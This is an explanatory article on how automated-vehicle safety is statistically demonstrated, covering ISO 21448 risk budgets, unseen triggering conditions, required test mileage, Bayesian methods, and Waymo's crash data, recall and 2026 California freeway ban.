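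For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a 5.6 in 100,000 chance of a severe or fatal injury per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is about 1.1 such injuries per million hours. The example's human drivers cause 0.15 per million hours across all scenarios, so this scenario alone was about seven times the entire budget. The paper cautions that its numbers were chosen to explain the method and are not an estimate for BMW's actual car.

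They then found that the car's speed contributed most to the risk. At higher speeds, the sensors detected the other vehicle later and the car needed more distance to stop. They rejected a lower speed limit for the system because customers could then use it much less often, and faster processing of the sensor signals because it would cause more needless braking. The fleet data showed that the blocking vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, so the authors limited how much faster than those lanes the car may drive, a solution they would not have found by only multiplying probabilities.

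The simulation result has a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.1 in 100,000, but this covers only sampling error. The interval could be just as narrow if the engineers had left an important factor out of the network. The simulation also cannot include a scenario that nobody has thought of. Werling and colleagues know of no method that is guaranteed to find every hazard, and they want manufacturers to keep monitoring cars after release, partly because automated cars may change the traffic around them.

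### Conditions that nobody has listed

Putze and colleagues' formula has the same gap, because it assumes that all harm comes from combinations the engineers have identified. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes real-world triggering conditions as infinite in number and impossible to cover manually. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend the criticism to industry standards in general, which concentrate on identified hazards even though driverless cars operate in an open world.

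Engineers cannot estimate the frequency of each condition they don't know about. They may still be able to estimate the combined frequency of all of them, from how often new ones turn up during testing. The standard statistical tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

unseen share ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of events observed, and N₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. An event whose type appears nowhere else in the records would have surprised somebody who had seen all the others. The proportion of such events, N₁/N, is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a type not seen before.

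Suppose test cars brake needlessly 100 times in a million hours, and engineers trace every event to a triggering condition. If five conditions occurred exactly once, about 5% of future events will come from conditions the engineers have not yet seen. That is about five events per million hours, half of what the earlier budget allowed for each condition. The manufacturer could reserve this amount for unknown conditions and tighten the limits on the known ones to make room for it.

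Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a related approach to decide when testing can stop. They treat the search for types of driving scenario as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets somebody has to buy to get every card in a series. They use driving data to derive a statistical guarantee that no scenario type is missing. If n types are equally common, seeing them all takes about n × (ln n + 0.58) observations on average, or around 520 for 100 types. If some types are much rarer than others, the rarest ones largely determine how many observations are needed.

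A complete list of scenario types can still miss triggering conditions. An engineer may have listed pedestrians crossing the road without knowing that the car has trouble with pedestrians in yellow. For the same reason, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain.

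Both statistical methods depend on how engineers group the events they record. If they file every case of needless braking under "sensor error", no type will occur only once and the estimated unseen share will be zero. If they record the exact lighting, road and traffic each time, every event will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. The methods also assume that future driving resembles the test drives. A count from Arizona could be misleading in a city with snow, and a software update can create new failures.

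### The heavy tail

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that there may be too many rare conditions for a developer to find and fix. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car could meet any of 100 surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The second could meet any of 100,000, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The second case has a heavy tail, meaning that each surprise is very unlikely but together they account for much of the risk.

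Both developers test for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. The first sees each surprise about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. The second sees only 1% of its surprises, so fixing them increases the distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The last two rows of the table were calculated from Koopman's figures using the Good–Turing estimate and the coupon collector's formula.

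| | 100 possible surprises | 100,000 possible surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises found in 1 billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those | Very long | 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share | Close to 0% | About 99% |
| Average distance needed to find all of them | 520 million miles | 1.2 trillion miles |

With a heavy tail, a developer can't complete the list, which is a serious problem for the coupon collector's approach. The Good–Turing estimate would still correctly show the second developer that almost everything was unseen, but it wouldn't help find the remaining problems. Koopman's figures are invented, and he puts a question mark on his slide after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. A developer could use the Good–Turing estimate to check which of the two cases its own car resembles.

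Severity is harder to handle because the estimate counts surprises but doesn't measure how much harm they would do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample would probably miss the grand prize, which matters more than all the small wins. Similarly, an unseen condition could add very little to the rate of needless braking but a lot to the number of deaths.

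Koopman also doubts that developers can always fix the problems they find, citing a March 2026 report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. Many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian has a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman thinks it will take at least a decade to handle enough of these cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if it is possible at all.

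In the meantime, robotaxi companies have their cars contact remote human assistants when the driving software's confidence is low. In terms of the ISO formula, this adds a person who may be able to prevent the accident, but only if the car requests help in time. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The unfamiliarity that causes the car's mistake can therefore also stop it from requesting help, so a manufacturer cannot treat the two failures as independent and multiply their probabilities.

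## How many miles it takes to show that the limit is met

In the invented example above, the car may brake needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours. Driving 10,000 hours without braking needlessly would not show that it meets this limit, because a car exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of doing that by luck. The test has to be long enough that such luck is unlikely.

### From a rate to a distance

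ISO 21448 uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of events that occur independently and at a constant average rate. If failures occur at rate A and the car drives a distance d, the expected number of failures is A × d, and the chance of seeing none is

P(no failures) = e^(−A × d)

The manufacturer sets A to the accepted rate and decides how large a chance of passing by luck it will tolerate. This chance is α, and the confidence level is 1 − α. Setting e^(−A × d) equal to α gives the failure-free distance:

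d = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the required distance or driving time is 3 divided by the accepted rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The car in the example has to drive 30,000 hours without braking needlessly. Showing that the emergency-braking limit of one event in 12 million km is met takes 36 million km without an event.

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues say its worked example uses 67%, and that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. That factor fits a level of 63%, where the required distance is 1 divided by the rate. At 63%, more than a third of cars exactly at the limit would pass. Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten a test, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that doing so without a good reason may look like negligence.

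Passing at 95% confidence means that a car at the limit or worse would pass at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the car meets the limit. Even a car with half the accepted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a car needs a failure rate 58 times lower than the limit.

A manufacturer can improve those odds by allowing a few failures and driving further, as long as it decides this beforehand. The distance then follows from the chance of seeing k failures or fewer:

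Σ e^(−A × d) × (A × d)^i / i! ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to k

The table shows the results at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Distance, in multiples of 1/A | Chance of passing at half the accepted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 57% | Over 99% |

### Why the manufacturer cannot simply drive on

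Suppose the car brakes needlessly after 25,000 of the planned 30,000 hours. The manufacturer might want to continue to about 47,000 hours, the length of a test that allows one failure. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the rules of the test forbid this, because an extension gives a car that doesn't meet the limit another chance to pass by luck.

A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a 2.6% chance of failing it and then passing the extension. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, although the manufacturer would still be claiming 95% confidence. A second extension, to the 63,000 hours that two failures require, raises the total to 9.4%. If the manufacturer kept extending the test indefinitely, every car exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

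Engineers will often want to fix whatever caused the failure. The modified car is a different system, so its test starts from zero.

### The RAND figures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this kind of calculation to deaths on US roads. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

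Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes many more miles, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. Showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. Random variation alone would often move the second number up or down by ten, so a much shorter test could not reliably tell the two rates apart. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

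| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

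*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, cites RAND for a figure of 5 billion miles, rather than 11 billion, to show a 20% improvement. Both figures are in RAND's original report and in the journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016). A car that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing a 5-billion-mile test, so 11 billion is the more useful figure for planning.

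The SAE paper also objects that RAND used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little for small improvements, where the test would record dozens of deaths, but a lot for large ones. For a car that is 90% safer, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, but by RAND's own calculation, even driving that far without a death would not show that the car is as safe as a human driver. The exact method in the first table gives about 435 million miles, with one death allowed.

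Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic because they treated the death rate from human driving as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the benchmark would be out of date by the end of a test lasting decades.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set a stricter goal. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, it would take 30 million miles to show that a machine matches human drivers and 30 billion to show that it meets the goal.

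Most of the difference between their 30 million miles and RAND's 275 million comes from the inputs. They assume about three times as many deaths per mile, and they divide 1 rather than 3 by that rate, which gives only 63% confidence. Their own goal would require 90 billion miles at 95% confidence.

They also argue that developers should not rely on mileage. They propose formal rules for the car's decisions that would prevent it from ever causing an accident, so only the sensing would need statistical testing. With redundant sensors, they think about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. This estimate depends on the sensors failing independently.

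### What the calculation takes for granted

A manufacturer has to assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, that the test roads resemble the roads its customers use, and that the software stays the same. When these assumptions are wrong, the car can easily look safer than it is.

The failure rate can be higher in rain than in sunshine without invalidating the test, provided that the test includes both in the right proportions. A rate that rises over time is a bigger problem. Thirty thousand hours of testing with new sensors provide little evidence of how often the same car will fail years later, when its lenses are scratched and traffic has changed.

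Driving without failures is much weaker evidence if failures come in groups. Suppose the car's needless braking always comes in bursts of five, for instance because a stretch of roadworks sets it off repeatedly. At the accepted failure rate, bursts are five times rarer than single failures would be. The chance of getting through 30,000 hours without one is then 55% instead of 5%, and the manufacturer would need 150,000 hours for the same confidence. Similarly, a hundred identical cars driving in the same snowstorm do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for such dependence by adding the probability that one failure directly follows another.

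Unrepresentative roads have much the same effect. If all the needless braking happens on city streets, which make up half of customers' driving but only a fifth of the test, a car at the limit has a 30% chance of passing. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, note that the value of each test mile falls quickly if most of the miles are on the same quiet highways. The people in the test cars also affect the failure count. Kalra and Paddock describe trained operators who take over when a failure is imminent. Engineers then work out what the car would have done, so some recorded failures are judgements about crashes that didn't happen.

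The assumption of unchanged software is the hardest to keep. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means starting the test again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is almost as strict, requiring evidence from the same version of the software and some road testing for every version. A developer with a hundred cars would have to keep the software unchanged for 12.5 years to complete RAND's shortest test for deaths. Few companies would do this, and it would be bad for safety if they knew of faults they could fix.

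### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce road testing. They rate each method on whether a manufacturer can calculate the reduction, what could make the result invalid, what is missing before anyone can use the method, and how much the tester has to know about the system's internals. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

Sequential testing removes the ban on extending the test. After every hour, the tester compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, for example that the car is at the limit and that it is ten times better. The tester stops when one explains them sufficiently better than the other. With a 5% chance of passing a car at the limit and a 20% chance of rejecting one that is ten times better, the car in the example would pass after about 31,000 hours without a failure. Each failure would add about 26,000 hours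 to the hours needed to pass, but a failure in the first 8,000 hours would cause the tester to reject the car.

The minimum distance is no shorter than in the ordinary test, but a single failure need not invalidate years of driving. The guarantee depends on choosing the hypotheses correctly. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal that compared a car at the limit with a worse one. That comparison shortens the test but gives some cars that miss the limit a greater chance of passing than the tester intended.

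Bayesian statistics lets a tester start from a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with test results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, requires 3/A, as before. Jeffreys' prior, also common, gives more weight to low rates and requires only 1.9/A. Choosing it would cut the required driving by over a third without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn knowledge about earlier systems into a better prior.

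Engineers can instead measure something that happens more often than the failure. The chain of probabilities from injury back to braking is one example, and they can extend it into the software. Before an emergency brake acts needlessly, the software has to predict a collision that isn't going to happen, and most such predictions don't lead to braking. If at most 1 in 100 does, a limit of one needless braking in 10,000 hours becomes a limit of one false prediction in 100 hours, which is much quicker to check.

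But the engineers also have to show that the figure of 1 in 100 is right. For 95% confidence overall, each of the two estimates needs 97.5%, because they share the permitted error. That takes about 370 false predictions without any braking. At one every 100 hours, collecting them takes 37,000 hours, longer than the direct test. The method saves time only if the 1 in 100 figure comes from other data, such as recordings from an earlier model. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the manufacturer then has to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction as the new car would, and that there is no established method for showing this.

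Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Engineers record how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to the point of contact. Hydrologists can estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels in a similar way. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, the method gave collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics and took far less driving than an ordinary test, but the results were sensitive to how the engineers measured closeness.

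I would expect the method to work best for collisions that are extreme versions of ordinary driving, such as braking slightly too late.

A car that fails to recognise a certain kind of pedestrian may hit one without ever having had a near miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting how often a test driver takes over, because the link between near-accidents and accidents may not hold in rare, difficult cases.

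Manufacturers can also deliberately choose test routes where failures are more likely, but they then have to correct for the choice. If roadworks are ten times as common on the test route as in normal driving, each failure at roadworks counts as a tenth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and researchers often use it in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to test drives, where a route differs from normal driving in too many ways to describe with a few numbers. Manufacturers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is always switched off, without any such correction.

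Simulation could provide almost unlimited mileage, but the simulator must be shown to be accurate, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue is as hard as testing the car. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software, but the next version occasionally behaves in a strange way that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator will miss this problem if its simulated drivers don't react to the behavior as people would.

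Replaying recorded sensor data through new software avoids some of this, because the scenes are real. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it can spare a manufacturer a new round of road testing after each software change during development. It works less well after a hardware change, since a camera with a different resolution or position would have recorded something else. The other drivers in a recording also cannot respond to what the new software does, so replay is better for testing perception than for testing decisions.

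Scenario tests produce much information about known dangers, but there is no agreed way to convert it into miles. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for sufficient coverage. Engineers also cannot assume that a car that copes with a pedestrian at 40 and 50 km/h will cope at 45, because researchers have shown that behaviour does not always change smoothly between test points.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing, and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Even scenario tests need data from real roads to show that the list of scenarios is complete. They report that a draft ISO document suggests Level 3 systems need about as much real-world driving as current Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises. That distance is feasible, but it does not follow from the formula, which would require an infeasible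 distance if engineers applied it to Level 3 in the same way.

### An older limit on what testing can show

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft decades earlier. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show that it meets this limit, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 34 years.

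In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought targets such as one failure per billion hours were reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. But they were concerned that nobody could show that complex software met the target.

Finding and fixing faults improves a program's reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose from about 6,400 to 74,000. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about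 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. But even after a year without a failure, a tester who started with a flat prior can give the program only a 50% chance of getting through another year.

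They concluded that no method at the time could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software. Combining tests with other evidence helped, but not enough. Standards have not fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

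At 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate corresponds to about 270 deaths per billion hours, so matching human drivers is hundreds of times less demanding than meeting the airliner target. Other evidence can therefore make more of a difference. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

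### Conservative Bayesian inference

A manufacturer normally has other evidence, such as simulations or the verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. This evidence is hard to use without adding unsupported assumptions. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no engineer knows enough to do that, so some of the details have to be invented. When a test produces few failures or none, those details can determine the result.

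Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask for much less. The engineer states a goal for the failure rate, ε, and their confidence before road testing, θ, that the car has reached it. Many different priors fit these two statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test and reports that figure.

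If there are no failures, the worst case is simple. The car is either exactly at the goal, with probability θ, or just worse than the limit p that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate. The number of miles needed to reach confidence c is then approximately

n = ln[ c / (1 − c) × (1 − θ) / θ ] / (p − ε)

In the paper's example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a car a hundred times safer. An engineer who is 90% confident of having reached the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. A car that meets the goal would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate would do so 47% of the time. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

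The table gives the paper's figures for 10% and 90%, and the same formula supplies the others.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's 275 million miles is close to what an engineer would need if they started out thinking the car was as likely as not to meet the goal. But confidence means something different in each case. RAND's confidence level describes how often a car that misses the goal would pass the test, while the engineer's Bayesian confidence is the probability that this car meets the goal, given their starting belief.

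The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the engineer leaves unspecified, but it uses the stated confidence unchecked. Someone who starts out 95% sure needs no driving at all. Between the last two rows, a five-percentage-point increase in stated confidence removes the need for 69 million miles of driving, and Betschinske and colleagues object that there is no standard way to justify such a confidence level.

 

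A death during the test greatly increases the distance required. Zhao, Robu and colleagues extended the method to tests with failures, assuming that no car can have a rate below one death in 10^15 miles. Under their theorem, the engineer who was 90% confident needs about 1.6 billion miles if one death occurs, instead of 69 million. The worst-case prior now gives the good car that minimum rate, which makes a death so unlikely that it is strong evidence for the bad car. The ordinary test that allows one death needs 435 million miles, so the engineer's strong prior belief saves a lot of driving if no one dies but requires more driving after one death.

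The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineer's goal, however far the car drives, because the engineer has not said how likely the car is to meet a stricter one.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues base the starting confidence mainly on backup systems that do not use machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional means. Such a system might also ease the problem of software updates, because if it prevents most deaths and stays the same, the car's overall death rate could remain roughly constant while the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, because each new version of the driving software may make different mistakes for the backup to catch.

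## What the record of driverless fleets can and cannot show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. RAND's shortest test for deaths requires 275 million miles without a death. The fleet cannot pass this test because its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. The same mileage is much stronger evidence about injuries because they are far more common.

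### Waymo's count and its human benchmark

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table were calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes, and the intervals from the Poisson distribution.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction (95% interval) |
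|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The last interval is wide because it is based on only three serious crashes. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Uncertainty about the human rate adds almost nothing to the width, since human drivers in these areas cover billions of miles.

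The data on Waymo's crashes comes from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 from every company running automated vehicles. The human benchmark comes from police records and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense areas.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but would look twice as bad if compared with the number of crashes per mile.

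NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where a careful driver can do little about the car behind. Waymo's cars had 88 of these where human drivers would have had 169, so they now make up nearly half of all the cars' injury crashes.

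The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023), also by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. The figure has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Waymo employees did this work, but anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

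### An outside check

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set conditions. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

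The two studies find a difference in the same direction, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure averages over the whole urban area while Waymo's reflects the streets its cars use.

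Comparing Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with the IIHS benchmark of 1.49 is deliberately harsh on Waymo, but it still gives a 55% reduction. The true reduction is probably larger, because Waymo's count includes injuries too slight for most people to report.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their sample, 31 of 64, had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the drop in injuries, though they may explain some of it.

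Estimating the rate of one type of crash takes more data than estimating the overall rate. The IIHS sample contained only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's longer record contains 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

The benchmark, like national accident figures, includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

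Other companies have no comparable record. NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for the IIHS comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which covers every company but cannot show how often each company's vehicles crash.

Crash data also leave out some problems a driverless car can cause. If a Waymo stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits the crash, because police records also omit vehicles that made no contact. According to a report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and such events rarely appear in the federal data.

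### Two deaths where people might have caused three

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo's fleet has driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 42% chance of two or fewer deaths over that distance. Even zero deaths would have fallen just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers.

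The IIHS data allow a closer match, because that rate counts people killed and Waymo's method counts vehicles involved. Human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. If the two known crashes are the only ones, the result looks better for Waymo, but the 95% interval still runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to 21% more.

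It is not clear that a self-driving car caused the death in either crash. *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, from humanoidliability.pages.dev, describes a collision of several vehicles, including a Tesla, that killed one person in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. On 14 September that year, an 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a turning self-driving car in Tempe, near Phoenix. Seconds later, a Chevrolet Camaro struck him and its driver left the scene, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025).

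According to Waymo's report to NHTSA on the Tempe crash, the car had its indicator on and had slowed for a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. Waymo still had to file the crash as a fatality. Its comparison with human drivers also counts crashes regardless of fault, and the "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths. The published percentages imply one such crash in the Phoenix area and two in San Francisco, so both deaths may well be among the three in the table.

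With so few deaths, the result could change considerably if both sides of the comparison left out crashes that someone else caused.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths and does not report them separately. A test that allowed two deaths would take about 580 million miles, and Waymo would have had to choose that test in advance.

### Deciding before there was a record

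Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, and its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. At the crash rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, people driving that distance would be expected to have 0.14 crashes with injuries. A fleet seven times worse would be expected to have about one, so crash statistics from driverless operation could not have justified the launch.

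Waymo bases its release decisions on a procedure closer to the one in ISO 21448. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests each candidate version of the software and hardware against those criteria. The tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and how Waymo operates the service. Waymo then uses a safety case as an independent check on whether the procedure is sound.

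Some of the evidence comes from simulated conflicts, in which Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. This comparison can use a careful driver as the benchmark because it does not require mileage data. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

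These simulations are useful evidence about the ways people already die on the road, but they can't show whether a driverless car would cause deaths in new ways.

Waymo describes crash data, which are collected after release, as a check on its approval procedure and says they are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. A low injury rate supports the procedure because it suggests that the software versions Waymo approved were good on average. It is weaker evidence for any particular version because the published figures pool them all. Comparing the mileage in the two studies shows that Waymo drove about four-fifths of its total after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent software, but a faulty update could still go unnoticed.

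### School buses and roadworks

One such update, which reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, when a car met a stopped school bus, the new version sometimes determined that the car was blocking a priority vehicle and should move. The car then drove past the bus. Earlier versions also made cars clear the way for priority vehicles, but this behaviour appeared only with the new release. The case shows why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the mileage count after every change to the planning code.

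Waymo said it had fully deployed a correction by 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents took place after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

Waymo's problem on freeways was roadworks. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

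California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, under both the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures and earlier restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo stressed that the incidents at the Route 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions.

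Waymo then suspended all freeway driving, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo's 82% figure could not have settled whether the ban was justified, because it covers only surface streets. An average that included freeways might not have helped much either. Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If they had badly injured road workers in ten more crashes, they would still have had 78% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. ISO 21448 covers such cases with a separate condition for known scenarios.

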